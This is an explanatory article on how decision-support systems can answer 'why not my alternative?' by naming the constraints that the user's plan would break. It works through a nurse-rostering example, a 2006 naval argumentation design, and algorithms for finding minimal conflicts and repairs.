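# Explaining a recommendation by the constraints the user's alternative would break

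## What does a user want to know when a system recommends an unexpected plan?

A decision-support system is software that recommends a course of action to a person, who remains free to do something else. Companies use such systems to schedule staff, food production and construction projects, and a hospital can use one to draw up its nurses' duty roster. When a recommendation surprises the person who has to act on it, they may ask why the system didn't choose the plan they had in mind. One way to answer is to name the constraints that their plan would break. *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control* (Irandoust and Benaskeur, 2006) proposed that a system should record those constraints while it computes its recommendation, so that it can present them if the user objects. The paper's intended users were naval operators deciding which threat to engage first, but the same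 approach could work for other problems with constraints.

### Plans, constraints and preferences

Many of these systems treat their task as an optimisation problem. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) describe the parts of such a problem in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*. Decision variables stand for real choices, such as whether a given nurse works on Friday night. A solution gives every variable a value. In everyday terms, it is a plan, such as a completed roster. Constraints are conditions that an acceptable solution has to meet, and an objective function scores the solutions so that the system can look for the best one. The system minimises f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m, where x is the list of choices, f₀ is the objective and each fᵢ encodes one constraint. A plan that meets every constraint is feasible, and the system recommends the best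 feasible plan it finds.

A plan may leave a preference unmet, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) lists four hard constraints, including that a nurse must have the skill a shift requires, and seven soft constraints with penalties, such as 10 points for giving a nurse a shift she asked to avoid and 30 for each nurse short of the ideal staffing level. The sample roster in the rules is feasible because it breaks no hard constraint, but it still incurs 1,695 penalty points, 70 of them for seven shifts given to nurses who had asked not to work them.

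Whoever writes the model decides which requirements are constraints and which are preferences. The contest forbids staffing a shift below its minimum. But the nurse scheduler that Merhout and Inclezan (2026) built in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* may understaff a shift as long as someone is on duty, for a penalty of 5 points plus one for each missing nurse.

Constraints also differ in what a user can do about them. Nobody in the conversation can lift a non-relaxable constraint, such as a legal rule, but someone can lift a relaxable one, for instance by waiting or by freeing a piece of equipment. Irandoust and Benaskeur, who draw this distinction, also call relaxable constraints "soft", which can be confusing because in rostering a soft constraint is a preference. A plan that doesn't meet a preference scores lower but is still feasible, whereas a relaxable constraint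 blocks the plan until someone lifts it.

### One night shift and three nurses

Suppose that one nurse must cover Friday night. The candidates are Ana, Ben and Cem, and four constraints apply:

- k1: the nurse must hold an intensive-care certificate. Cem has none.
- k2: the nurse must not be on approved leave. Ana is.
- k3: nobody works a day shift and the night that follows. Cem has Friday's day shift.
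- k4: the nurse must stay within a weekly cap on hours. All three would.

Constraints k1, k3 and k4 are non-relaxable. Constraint k2 is relaxable, since Ana could agree to move her leave. (The contest rules are milder on the last point of each kind: there, requests for days off and limits on a nurse's total assignments are both soft.)

The system recommends Ben. The head nurse wants Ben off that night. She might put her alternative in full, as "Cem instead" or "Ana instead", or only in part, as "not Ben". With so few candidates, a table settles what each choice would break:

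| Who covers Friday night | k1 certificate | k2 leave | k3 day then night | k4 hours cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | meets | breaks | meets | meets |
| Ben | meets | meets | meets | meets |
| Cem | breaks | meets | breaks | meets |

Choosing Cem instead would break constraints k1 and k3, and choosing Ana would break k2. Ben is the only feasible choice, so the objective function doesn't affect the recommendation. It is worth telling the head nurse only about the constraints that her alternatives break. The answer can omit k4 because none of the three choices breaks it, although the system had to check it for each of them.

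The two alternatives also fail in different ways. Cem couldn't work the night shift even if a colleague took over his Friday day shift, because he lacks the certificate. Ana could work it if she gave up her leave, which is for her and the head nurse to discuss.

### Where the surprise comes from

Suppose the head nurse considered only two of the four constraints, Ana's leave and the weekly hours. Cem satisfies both and leaves Ben free, so she expects Cem. The system tests all four constraints and returns Ben. Irandoust and Benaskeur call this an expectation failure, meaning that the system's solution differs from the one the user had foreseen. In their view, this happens because a person can consider very few constraints at a time and so works on a simplified version of the problem, while a program can handle many more.

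Removing a constraint can only add feasible plans, so the best plan in the user's simplified problem scores at least as well as the best plan in the full problem, provided that both use the same objective. Suppose every roster that uses Ben has a penalty of 1, to reflect the head nurse's wish, and every other roster has a penalty of 0. Under k2 and k4 alone, the best choice is Cem, with a penalty of 0. Under all four constraints, it is Ben, with a penalty of 1. The head nurse is therefore right that her plan beats the recommendation by her own measure. Irandoust and Benaskeur make the same observation about naval operators, whose foreseen solution may be closer to the ideal than the system's. The system needs to tell the head nurse about k1 and k3, the constraints she is missing, because praising Ben would not explain the recommendation.

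They offer no data for the claim about how many constraints a person can consider, and overlooked constraints are only one reason a user and a system may disagree. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) traces the same mismatch to several sources. The user may have different preferences from the ones in the model, or may have no definite plan, only a sense of what a good one would look like. An expert may also know something that would improve the plan. In the paper's experiments on harder problems, adding the kind of constraints that users' questions imply sometimes led the planning software to a markedly better plan, so its first plan had not been the best available. A surprised user has therefore not necessarily overlooked anything. The head nurse may know that Ben has had a terrible week, which no variable in the model represents.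 Telling her that Cem lacks a certificate explains what prevents her from giving Ben time off, but it does not refute her reason for wanting to.

There is better evidence that surprise prompts people to ask for explanations. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites two earlier findings, by Gregor and Benbasat in 1999 and by Lim and Dey in 2009, that users ask for explanations when they notice an anomaly or when a program's behavior seems inappropriate to them. In the interviews behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, people felt less need to look further when the prediction matched their expectations, and one person might "not even waste my time" on checking explanations. But one participant, imagining a house valuation they agreed with, still wanted the reasons so they could answer anyone who called the price too high. A head nurse who has to tell Ben that he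 is working on Friday might also want reasons to give him.

### "Why not Cem?" is a different question from "How did you compute this?"

When an outcome differs from what people expected, they tend to mention the expected outcome in their question. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025), which discusses non-experts and the household robots they generally trust, says that users stop asking "why?" and ask why the expected thing did not happen. Philosophers call this a contrastive question. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, gives its form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which did not. In a roster, the fact is the recommendation and the foil is the user's alternative.

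Whether an explanation answers a question depends on the foil, the alternative the questioner had in mind. In Miller's example, a woman, Elizabeth, opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one if the questioner expected her to switch on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Similarly, in the nurse example, "Ben holds an intensive-care certificate" answers "why Ben and not Cem?" but not "why Ben and not Ana?", since Ana holds one too.

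A contrastive answer can also be much shorter than a complete one. The system would have to go through every constraint for every nurse to fully explain why it chose Ben, but it needs only k2 to explain why Ana is not on the shift. The difference in length hardly matters with three nurses. However, the largest problems in the rostering contest have 120 nurses and cover eight weeks, and a complete explanation at that size would be of little use to anyone running a ward.

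Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people from outside the field three short animations of plans: a family crossing a river, parcels travelling by truck and aeroplane, and a robot placing objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and the researchers counted 151 (89.9% of the total) as contrastive questions about decisions in the plan. The researchers had told participants to ask only about such decisions for the second and third animations, which would push up the count. But they gave no such instruction for the first animation, and 65 of the 67 questions about it were also why-questions.

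The coding is a bigger worry than the instructions. Where a participant named no alternative, the researchers supplied one, so that "why A?" became "why A rather than not A?". The largest group, with 75 questions, covers why the plan includes an action rather than leaving it out. Only 35 questions name a particular action that the participant expected instead. Miller reports that some philosophers deny that every plain why-question implies a contrast. The study is decent evidence, on toy problems, that people ask why a plan contains a particular choice, but weaker evidence that they already have a rival plan worked out.

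The system has more to answer when the user's alternative is vague than when it is precise. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021), a decision-support system for cases where an expert user is responsible for the final plan, lets the user state only some actions and their order. Such a fragment stands for every plan that contains it. In the same way, "Not Ben" stands for every roster without Ben, and the system has to show what goes wrong with each of them: k2 for Ana, and k1 and k3 for Cem. The paper also separates alternatives that no valid plan can contain from those that only raise the plan's cost. Cem's case is of the first kind. Lera-Leri and colleagues give an example closer to the second, in which a student asks why a degree planner recommends a course on cybersecurity instead of one on computational finance. The planner replies that the finance course is an elective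 whose skills do not matter for the job the student wants, while cybersecurity teaches one that does. The example mentions no rule that keeps the student out of the finance course.

An honest answer to "How did you compute this?" would describe the order in which the program tried the candidates, and what it discarded and when. The head nurse could follow every step and still have to work out for herself what disqualifies Cem. She would also get the same account whether she had hoped for Cem or for Ana. The answer to "Why not Cem?" depends on the alternative and hardly at all on the procedure, because Cem would still break k1 and k3 even if a different program might reach Ben by another route.

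Some users do need to know the procedure, or at least how the model works in general. Krarup and colleagues recall a project to automate drilling in which people at first asked mostly general questions, to check that the model was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked about particular actions in particular plans. The head nurse is at that later stage.

Builders of expert systems, the rule-based advisers of the 1970s and 1980s, ran into a version of this distinction early. MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections, generated its explanations from a trace, a record of the steps it had executed. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout objected that a trace shows what a program did but not why that was reasonable. His test case was a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its trace reported that it had set a "factor of reduction"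 to 0.67 and added an entry to a list, but left out the medical reason for giving less of the drug. In informal trials in 1979, one user asked why the program called for a temporary reduction, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was facing surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Another user, who had expected a higher figure for one of the program's targets, asked how it was calculated. Surprise can therefore lead to questions about method too, and designers should not assume that every surprised user wants a comparison.

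Even so, why-not questions got little attention for decades. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) reviewed 217 studies from a 2016 search, and only 13 dealt with why a system had *not* given a particular output. Their count excludes systems that compute a single mathematically optimal solution, which include much of scheduling, but Lera-Leri and colleagues report that explanation has been neglected there too. In some of the newest work, on rosters, Merhout and Inclezan built a scheduler that answers a question about a nurse's shift by supposing a different assignment and finding the policies that the changed roster would violate.

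"Cem breaks k1 and k3" is partly a justification in Swartout's sense, because it shows why passing over Cem was reasonable under the rules. But it doesn't explain why the hospital requires the certificate. If the head nurse asks, whoever wrote k1 into the model has to answer, because the system can compute a good roster without that information.

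## How does the argumentation module proposed in 2006 work?

Irandoust and Benaskeur worked for Defence R&D Canada, a government research agency, and designed their module for use under time pressure. Their paper is only five pages long and leaves parts of the design as a sketch. It appeared in *CMNA VI* (Grasso, Kibble and Reed, 2006), the proceedings of a workshop on computational models of natural argument. The constraints that the module stores are a by-product of the search for a feasible plan, because the program has to work out which constraints a plan would break before it can rule that plan out.

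### Why an operator might reject the recommendation

The system produces two rankings of the threats, one by how dangerous they are and one by the order in which the ship should deal with them. Operators will tend to expect the two to match. According to Irandoust and Benaskeur, modern navies commonly set priorities from the danger ranking. They consider what the ship can do only later, when they plan the response, and revise the plan if nothing feasible is left. To someone working this way, a recommendation to handle the less urgent task first looks like a mistake, so the system has to give credible reasons for it.

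Conditions on board make rejection more likely. Operators work under stress and fatigue, and know they will have to answer for the outcome. The paper argues that this can leave them underconfident and preoccupied with what might go wrong.

Irandoust (2006) went further in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a report published six months before the workshop, arguing that people who will be held responsible for a decision will not accept a solution they had no part in working out, and may discard it if they also don't fully understand it. Doctors who used ONCOCIN, an expert system that suggested cancer treatments, complained most often about having to override its suggestions. Its designers turned it into a critiquing system, which lets the user propose a plan first and then comments on it.

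If that claim is right, explanations can solve only part of the problem, because the operator in the 2006 design still has no part in working out the recommendation. The module also doesn't take the operator's own plan as input. In the paper's examples, it assumes the operator would otherwise follow the danger ranking, so it can prepare its reasons before anyone objects. That assumption is sensible on a ship where everyone works from the same ranking. It would be harder to make on a hospital ward, where no ranking would show that the head nurse wants Ben to have Friday night off.

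Users can also trust a system too much. Irandoust describes a study by Guerlain and colleagues that compared a partly automated system with a critiquing system. When the computer's knowledge did not fit the case, practitioners made more errors with the partly automated system. The paper on the module covers only users who trust the system too little, although a persuasive reason can do harm when the model behind it is wrong.

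### Scoring a sequence of tasks

The module gets its reasons from a feasibility check, which Irandoust and Benaskeur call engageability assessment. The check gives each task a score, Es, of zero or more, which reflects how many options there are for carrying out the task at a given moment. A score of zero means that there is no way to do it. For two tasks in a row, A and then B, the score is

Es([A, B], t) = Es(A, t) × Es(B, t + d_A)

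where t is the present moment and d_A is the time that A takes. The formula multiplies the options for A now by the options that B will still have once A is done.

Suppose a radiographer has two patients to scan, one urgent and one routine. The urgent patient can use either of two scanners, now or later. The routine patient needs the newer scanner and has been injected with a tracer that will fade before anyone else's scan is over.

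| Order | Options for the first patient now | Options left for the second patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, then routine | 2 | 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Routine, then urgent | 1 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

Scanning the urgent patient first leaves no way to scan the other one, while the reverse order allows both scans. Multiplying the options gives the number of ways to complete both tasks, as long as the choice made for one doesn't restrict the other, so the product is zero if either task has no options. Adding them would give 2 for the impossible order and 3 for the possible one, which would make the impossible order look nearly as good.

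The score is a crude guide to which order is better. It counts options without weighing their quality, so two poor options count for more than one good one. It also leaves out harm from delay. If the urgent patient got worse while waiting but could still use both scanners, the recommended order would still score 2. In the paper, a separate process decides the order, and the feasibility check supports it by eliminating candidates that can't work.

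The module depends on the zero score for its explanations. When the user's preferred order scores zero, at least one constraint blocks it, and the system can name that constraint. When the user's order scores 1 and the other order scores 2, the user's order is feasible and breaks no constraint, so the system has none to store. The paper nevertheless treats zero as a special case of one order scoring lower than the other.

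Irandoust and Benaskeur also use the score to predict when expectation failures will occur. When the score is low, few plans are feasible, so the best of them is likely to be further from what the operator had in mind. If so, the module has to explain the most when the situation is most constrained, which on a ship is probably also when the operator has the least time to listen.

### Toulmin's model and its replacement

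Irandoust and Benaskeur first tried to turn the results of the check into reasons using a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002), a conference paper on the model, explains its elements with Toulmin's own example. A speaker claims that Harry is a British subject. When a challenger asks for a justification, the speaker replies that Harry was born in Bermuda, which is the data. The challenger then asks how this supports the claim, and the speaker gives the warrant, that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. The word "generally" is a qualifier, which indicates how strong the support is. A rebuttal names the exceptions, and if the challenger doubts the warrant itself, the speaker can offer backing for it.

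The naval paper fills in the six elements for a case in which the system recommends doing the less urgent task first. Without the technical detail, they look like this:

| Element | Content in the naval example |
|---|---|
| Data | Doing the urgent task first is infeasible, while the reverse order leaves options |
| Claim | Do the less urgent task first |
| Qualifier | The data "supports" the claim |
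| Warrant | By the end of the urgent task, the radar will have lost sight of the other one. In the reverse order, it will still see the urgent one |
| Backing | The equipment for both tasks needs the radar's guidance |
| Rebuttal | Unless the less urgent task is much less likely to succeed |

Irandoust and Benaskeur found that this argument, though good, doesn't suit an operator who disagrees. A warrant in Toulmin's model is a general rule, but the system has to give specific facts about the present situation. Backing is general knowledge of the field, which does little to help an operator who wants to know what factors the system considered. The operator may also accept the warrant and still object, because someone could change the conditions that make it true. For example, if the ship moved, the radar might not lose sight of the second task. The rebuttal is the closest thing in the model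 to an objection, but it contains an exception the speaker has thought of, which may have nothing to do with what the listener believes.

They therefore kept the step from data to recommendation and supported it with a three-part exchange in which the system gives an argument, the user objects, and the system responds. The strength of a reason in this setting depends on how well it answers the user's specific objections, regardless of how many other people might accept it. The paper draws here on the argumentation theorist Ralph Johnson, who argues that when a conclusion conflicts with what the audience already believes, the speaker has to address objections and rival positions as well as offer support.

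The naval paper's criticism of Toulmin goes a little too far. It calls his model deductive rather than dialectical, meaning that the model takes no account of the audience's beliefs. But in *Toulmin's Warrants* the data, the warrant and the backing are all answers to a challenger, which is already a kind of dialogue. The remaining difference is that Toulmin's challenger asks for more support, whereas a naval operator may propose to change the situation. To answer the operator, the system needs to know which of its reasons someone could remove, so it has to distinguish relaxable constraints from non-relaxable ones.

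### From rejected plans to stored reasons

The paper lists examples of both kinds. The non-relaxable constraints include the rules on when the ship may use force, the supply of ammunition, and whether the equipment is the right type for the task. For each relaxable constraint, the paper also gives something that could lift it:

| Relaxable constraint | What could lift it |
|---|---|
| Supporting equipment must be available | Free it |
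| Equipment must be undamaged | Repair it |
| Equipment must not be assigned to another task | Reassign it |
| The task must be within the equipment's coverage | Wait, or move the ship |
| Predicted performance must be good enough | Wait |

The right-hand column also lists the objections to expect. An operator who learns that a piece of equipment is assigned to another task will probably ask why the system doesn't reassign it.

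The module then works in four steps:

1. The feasibility check tests possible plans against the constraints of both kinds and discards any plan that breaks one or more of them.
2. During the check, the system stores the constraints that those plans would break in a database of possible arguments and responses.
3. A component called the response coordinator selects at most N reasons from the database and presents them proactively, before the operator has objected.
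4. If the operator objects anyway, the coordinator switches to reactive presentation and gives the remaining reasons one at a time for as long as the objections continue.

Storing the constraints at run time matters because they change with the situation. A radar that is busy now may be free in a minute, and a list written in advance would miss the change. With the constraints already stored, the system also doesn't have to reconstruct its reasons when the user objects, though keeping track of which constraints belong to which alternative is harder when there are many alternatives.

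If the user's alternative would break any non-relaxable constraint, the coordinator leaves out the relaxable ones, because Irandoust and Benaskeur treat one broken non-relaxable constraint as a sufficient reason. Some users may not find this rule satisfying. If the alternative would break only relaxable constraints, the coordinator chooses the N that the user seems most likely to mention.

In the roster example, under the paper's rule, either of the two non-relaxable constraints would be enough to reject "Cem instead". In response to "Ana instead", the module would give Ana's leave as its reason and prepare for the head nurse to ask whether Ana could move it.

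The paper doesn't say how large N should be, though it uses 2 in an example. It also doesn't say how the coordinator should estimate which objections are likely or which replies will persuade, except that the system draws on knowledge of the user. Irandoust's report gives reasons to doubt that this is easy. Almost none of the critiquing systems it covers used a model of the user to adapt their comments. Such models take a lot of resources to build, are never entirely satisfactory, and are hard to keep consistent as information changes.

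The limit itself is easier to defend. Irandoust and Benaskeur rule out a genuine dialogue between operator and system because there is no time for one. Irandoust also notes a conflict between keeping a critique short enough for interactive use and making it detailed enough to justify its conclusion. Giving a few reasons immediately and holding back the rest is a reasonable compromise if the system chooses the right ones to give.

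### Two situations and the prepared replies

The paper illustrates the module with two situations. In both, the ship faces two threats, and the system recommends acting on the less dangerous one because it has found no feasible way to act on the other. The operator's presumed alternative is to act on the more dangerous one.

In "Situation 1", the rules on the use of force forbid the user's alternative. The system presents this fact proactively and needs no other argument. Irandoust and Benaskeur say the user cannot object to it.

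In "Situation 2", the alternative would break only relaxable constraints. The system gives two reasons: the only available radar can't see the more dangerous threat from the ship's current position, and the other radar is assigned to another target. Neither reason is sufficient, so the operator can be expected to ask why the system doesn't lift the constraints. The paper works through two such objections to the first reason.

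One objection is that the ship should wait until the threat comes into the radar's view. The prepared reply is that the threat will by then be out of range of the ship's equipment, so waiting would satisfy one constraint but break another. In the notation of the feasibility score, the system has to check whether Es is above zero at any later time t + w, where w is the length of the wait. If it isn't, waiting won't help.

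The other objection is "move", meaning that the ship should change position so that the radar can see the threat. The paper gives five possible replies:

- an obstacle prevents the ship from moving
- there isn't enough time to move
- moving would jeopardise other tasks in progress
- moving would make the ship easier to detect
- moving would put more dangerous threats out of the radar's view

The paper presents all five as potential reasons why moving is not feasible. An obstacle or a lack of time makes the move impossible, but a ship can still move even if that makes it easier to detect. To reply honestly about detection, the system would have to present the operator's suggestion as possible but with a drawback, and it would need information about preferences as well as constraints.

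The replies also require more than the stored constraints, which cover only what the operator's alternative would break as things stand. "Wait and then act" and "move and then act" are different plans that may break different constraints, so the system has to check them separately. To answer without delay, it has to do this before the operator objects. The paper doesn't explain how the system would produce these replies or how many plans it should check. The number stays small if each plan uses only one remedy. But if an alternative would break five relaxable constraints and someone could lift any combination of them, there would be 31 combinations to consider.

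The ship needs only one radar for the task, so lifting *either* of the two radar constraints might be enough, whereas both of Cem's constraints would have to be lifted. The paper describes a set of unsatisfied constraints but doesn't say how the system would record this difference. A user who wants to make an alternative feasible needs to know whether one change is enough or several are needed together.

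### From the design to later systems

The paper reports no user test, so its statements about what operators will accept and which objections they will raise are predictions. Its claim that non-relaxable constraints persuade better than relaxable ones is also a prediction, which the paper derives from the logic of the two kinds of constraint. Irandoust and Benaskeur write that the whole system was "under design for implementation for the Canadian Navy" and that they were carrying out the same analysis for the process that ranks threats by danger.

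Five years later, in *Decision Support Tool for Anti-Ship Missile Defence Operations*, Benaskeur, Irandoust and colleagues (2011) described a planning system they had integrated into a simulation laboratory. The system still includes the feasibility check, as a stage that eliminates plans that would break hard constraints, and the operators' displays include "explanation facilities". But the paper describes no argumentation module and no database of objections and responses.

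Benaskeur and colleagues were also investigating a version in which the operator could suggest alternatives to the planner or impose constraints on it. The system would then have the user's actual alternative and wouldn't need to infer it from the danger ranking. The operator would also help work out the plan. Irandoust had argued that people need this involvement to accept a decision for which they are responsible.

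## How does a system find and store the constraints an alternative would break?

The 2006 naval paper describes a database of broken constraints, but it doesn't explain how a program should find what blocks a plan the user has only partly described. Constraint-solving research offers exact methods for this. Some of them are fast enough to run after the user objects, so a system may not need to store its reasons during the search.

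### Checking a plan that the user states in full

If the user's alternative settles every choice, the system can test each constraint against it and list the failures, as in the table for Friday night. This takes one test per constraint and no search, so storing the results in advance usually saves very little. It could save more when each test is slow, for example if the system has to simulate what a radar will detect once the ship has moved.

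On a real ward, few alternatives are that complete. The example has only one shift to fill, but in a roster for 120 nurses over eight weeks, "Cem instead" leaves almost everything else open. The system could keep the rest of the recommended roster and test only the swap, or it could let other shifts change too, and the answers may differ. The example treats Cem's Friday day shift as fixed, so k3 rules him out. If other shifts could change, someone else might take that day shift, and k3 would no longer rule Cem out.

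### Finding a minimal conflict for "not Ben"

"Not Ben", which we can call f, does not give the system a particular plan to test. It is compatible with each of the four constraints alone, because Ana meets k1, k3 and k4, and Cem meets k2. The conflict arises only when the constraints are combined. The system therefore adds f to the constraints and uses the solver, the program that searches for plans, to check whether any plan satisfies them all. None does, so the system looks for a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but can once any one is removed. Researchers call this a minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS.

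The deletion algorithm is the simplest way to find one:

1. Start with the full set of constraints, which no plan satisfies.
2. Take out one constraint and ask the solver whether any plan satisfies the rest.
3. If no plan does, discard the constraint for good. If some plan does, put the constraint back.
4. Do the same for every other constraint, once each.

The whole procedure fits into a loop of a few lines in PySAT's *A deletion-based MUS extractor*, a documentation page for a programming library. In the order k1, k2, k3, k4, it runs as follows on the nurse example:

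| Constraint taken out | Does any plan satisfy the rest? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | No: k2 excludes Ana, f excludes Ben and k3 excludes Cem | Discard k1 |
| k2 | Yes: Ana | Keep k2 |
| k3 | Yes: Cem, since k1 is already gone | Keep k3 |
| k4 | No: the same exclusions apply as in the first row | Discard k4 |

The algorithm returns {f, k2, k3}. Ben satisfied all the constraints before the system added f, so every conflict must include f, and the algorithm doesn't have to test it.

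One pass is enough because removing constraints never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. Ana became available when the algorithm removed k2, and she would still be available if it had removed other constraints too. The algorithm therefore never has to reconsider a constraint it has kept.

The order of the tests affects the result. If the algorithm tests k3 before k1, it discards k3 and returns {f, k1, k2}, which is also a minimal conflict. Either set shows that the head nurse can't have Ben off under the present constraints, but neither includes every constraint she might need to know about. The set {f, k2, k3} includes Ana's leave and Cem's day shift but omits the certificate, so she might find someone to cover Cem's day shift and only then discover that he still can't work the night.

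### From conflicts to repairs

To avoid that disappointment, the system can look for a minimal repair, also called a minimal correction subset (MCS). This is a set of constraints whose removal makes the alternative possible, where removing only some of them would not. For "not Ben" there are two minimal repairs that keep f. Lifting k2 makes Ana available, and lifting both k1 and k3 makes Cem available. The second repair is minimal despite being larger, because lifting only k1 or only k3 would make neither Ana nor Cem available.

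Repairs and conflicts determine each other. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) explains that a minimal repair is a minimal set containing at least one constraint from every minimal conflict. If the set missed a conflict, that conflict would remain after the repair. In the example, k2 belongs to both conflicts, so it is a repair on its own. The set {k1, k3} is also a repair because it contains one constraint from each conflict. The set {k1, k2} includes constraints from both conflicts too, but it isn't minimal because k2 alone is enough. {f} is also a repair, but choosing it means giving up the alternative.

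The rule also works in reverse, so a program that has all the minimal repairs can derive all the minimal conflicts without calling the solver again. Liffiton and colleagues credit the rule to Reiter and to de Kleer and Williams, who studied how to diagnose faulty equipment. In their work, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the engineer's observations, and a repair corresponds to a set of components whose failure would explain the fault.

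Repairs also record what the 2006 paper left out, the difference between Cem's two constraints and the two radar constraints (r1 and r2):

| Alternative | Minimal conflicts (each also includes the alternative) | Minimal repairs that keep the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ana instead | {k2} | {k2} |
| Cem instead | {k1}, {k3} | {k1, k3} |
| Not Ben | {k1, k2}, {k2, k3} | {k2}, {k1, k3} |
| Act on the more dangerous threat | {r1, r2} | {r1}, {r2} |

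Cem's two constraints form two separate conflicts, so both must be lifted. The two radar constraints form a single conflict, so lifting either one resolves it. A plain list of unmet constraints would show two entries in each case.

### QuickXplain

The deletion algorithm calls the solver once for every constraint, and each call may be a hard search problem. In 2004, Ulrich Junker published QuickXplain, which tries to discard many constraints at once. According to Rodler (2020), people now use it in fields as different as recommender systems and software verification, but often struggle to understand why it works.

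QuickXplain splits the constraints into two halves and checks whether the second half, together with whatever must hold in any case (here, f), already rules out every plan. If so, it drops the entire first half after a single call. If not, the conflict must include at least one constraint from the first half, so QuickXplain searches that half for the constraints it needs while holding the second half in place. It then searches the second half while holding only the constraints it has just found. It splits each half it searches in the same way until single constraints remain.

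On the nurse example, the halves are {k1, k2} and {k3, k4}. The second half and f leave Ana available, so QuickXplain has to search the first half. With k2, k3 and k4 in place, no plan is left even without k1, so it drops k1 and keeps k2. It then searches the second half with only f and k2 in place. Cem is available, so the conflict needs another constraint. Adding k4 still leaves Cem available, but adding k3 leaves no plan. The result is again {f, k2, k3}, after five calls compared with the deletion algorithm's four.

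The advantage appears in larger problems. Le, Felfernig and colleagues (2024), in *INFORMEDQX*, give the worst case as

2c × log₂(n/c) + 2c

solver calls, where n is the number of constraints and c is the number in the conflict. For a conflict of four constraints among 1,000, this comes to about 72 calls. For a conflict of 100 constraints, it comes to about 864, which is hardly better than testing them one by one. But an explanation with 100 constraints would be useless to a head nurse anyway.

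Another way to save calls is to have the solver return a conflict, which may contain superfluous constraints, and then trim it with the deletion algorithm. *Efficient MUS Extraction* describes this as the basic approach of modern tools for logical formulas. If the conflict contains 30 of the 1,000 constraints, the trimming takes 30 calls.

### Why a system can't usually list every conflict

A single conflict can leave out something important, but the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. For this reason, Bendík, Černá and Beneš (2017, *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*) call a complete list intractable in general.

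Suppose a larger ward has 20 nurses who could otherwise replace Ben, but each is unavailable for two separate reasons that apply to nobody else. To prove that nobody can replace him, the system needs one reason for each nurse and can choose either of the two, so there are 2²⁰ minimal conflicts, or more than a million. Yet there are only 20 minimal repairs that keep "not Ben", one for each nurse, and a table of the 40 reasons would contain the same information as the million conflicts. In other cases, the list of repairs is longer than the list of conflicts. Twenty unrelated conflicts with two constraints each would give more than a million minimal repairs, because the user could lift either constraint in each conflict.

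A system can still produce conflicts one by one and stop when it runs out of time. MARCO, an algorithm by Liffiton and colleagues, does this and records which sets of constraints it has classified as possible or impossible. It picks an unclassified set and uses the solver to check whether any plan satisfies it. If none does, MARCO shrinks the set to a minimal conflict and marks every set that contains this conflict as impossible. If a plan does, MARCO adds constraints until adding any other would rule out every plan, then marks every subset of the enlarged set as possible. The constraints left out form a minimal repair.

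With f always in force, the four nurse constraints form 16 sets. MARCO could settle them in four rounds:

| Set picked | What MARCO finds | Sets newly settled |
|---|---|---|
| {k1, k2, k3, k4} | Conflict {k2, k3} | 4 |
| {k1, k2, k4} | Conflict {k1, k2} | 2 |
| {k1, k3, k4} | Ana is possible, so {k2} is a repair | 8 |
| {k2, k4} | Cem is possible, so {k1, k3} is a repair | 2 |

Each round may take several solver calls. Bendík and colleagues designed a different algorithm to need fewer, and in their tests it found more conflicts than MARCO within the same time limits. Both algorithms are useful for explanation because they find some conflicts early, so the system can answer the head nurse before it finishes the map.

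### How long this takes in a real scheduling problem

The best evidence on response times comes from an aircraft manufacturer. *Modeling and Explaining an Industrial Workforce Allocation and Scheduling Problem* (Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues, 2025) studies a site where planners assign transport jobs, such as moving parts between hangars, to teams of workers. An eight-hour shift has 67.6 tasks on average. Fire drills, high winds, breakdowns and absences can make the assignment impossible, and planners must then revise it by hand. Because a task takes only 15 to 60 minutes, they have little time and often postpone the affected tasks.

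The researchers consulted the planners about realistic disruptions and generated 4,663 cases from three months of shifts. In the cases that could not be resolved by reassigning tasks, they wanted to show the planner a small set of tasks that the available teams could not cover together, or a set of requirements to drop. They compared an arbitrary minimal conflict with the smallest one, and did the same for repairs:

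| What the program looked for | Average time | Average number of constraints | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any minimal conflict | 1.13 s | 4.55 | 0.04% |
| The smallest conflict | 2.06 s | 4.42 | 5.81% |
| Any minimal repair | 0.88 s | 7.99 | 0% |
| The smallest repair | 0.82 s | 6.67 | 0% |

Looking for the smallest conflict nearly doubled the time and shortened the explanation by only about an eighth of a constraint. In the hardest cases, when two teams dropped out for the whole shift, about 30% of these searches timed out. The averages seem to cover only runs that finished, so they understate how long those searches take. Bleukx and colleagues conclude that the simpler method is the better choice, and their results support this. The smallest repair, however, is worth having, because it took no longer to find and was more than one constraint shorter.

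The size of an explanation depended heavily on the disruption. If every team was unavailable at once, a single task was enough to show the conflict. If one team was missing all day, conflicts averaged between nine and ten constraints, because the explanation had to show that the other teams were fully occupied. A head nurse would also need a longer explanation if no rule barred any individual nurse from Friday night but there were too few nurses to cover all the shifts.

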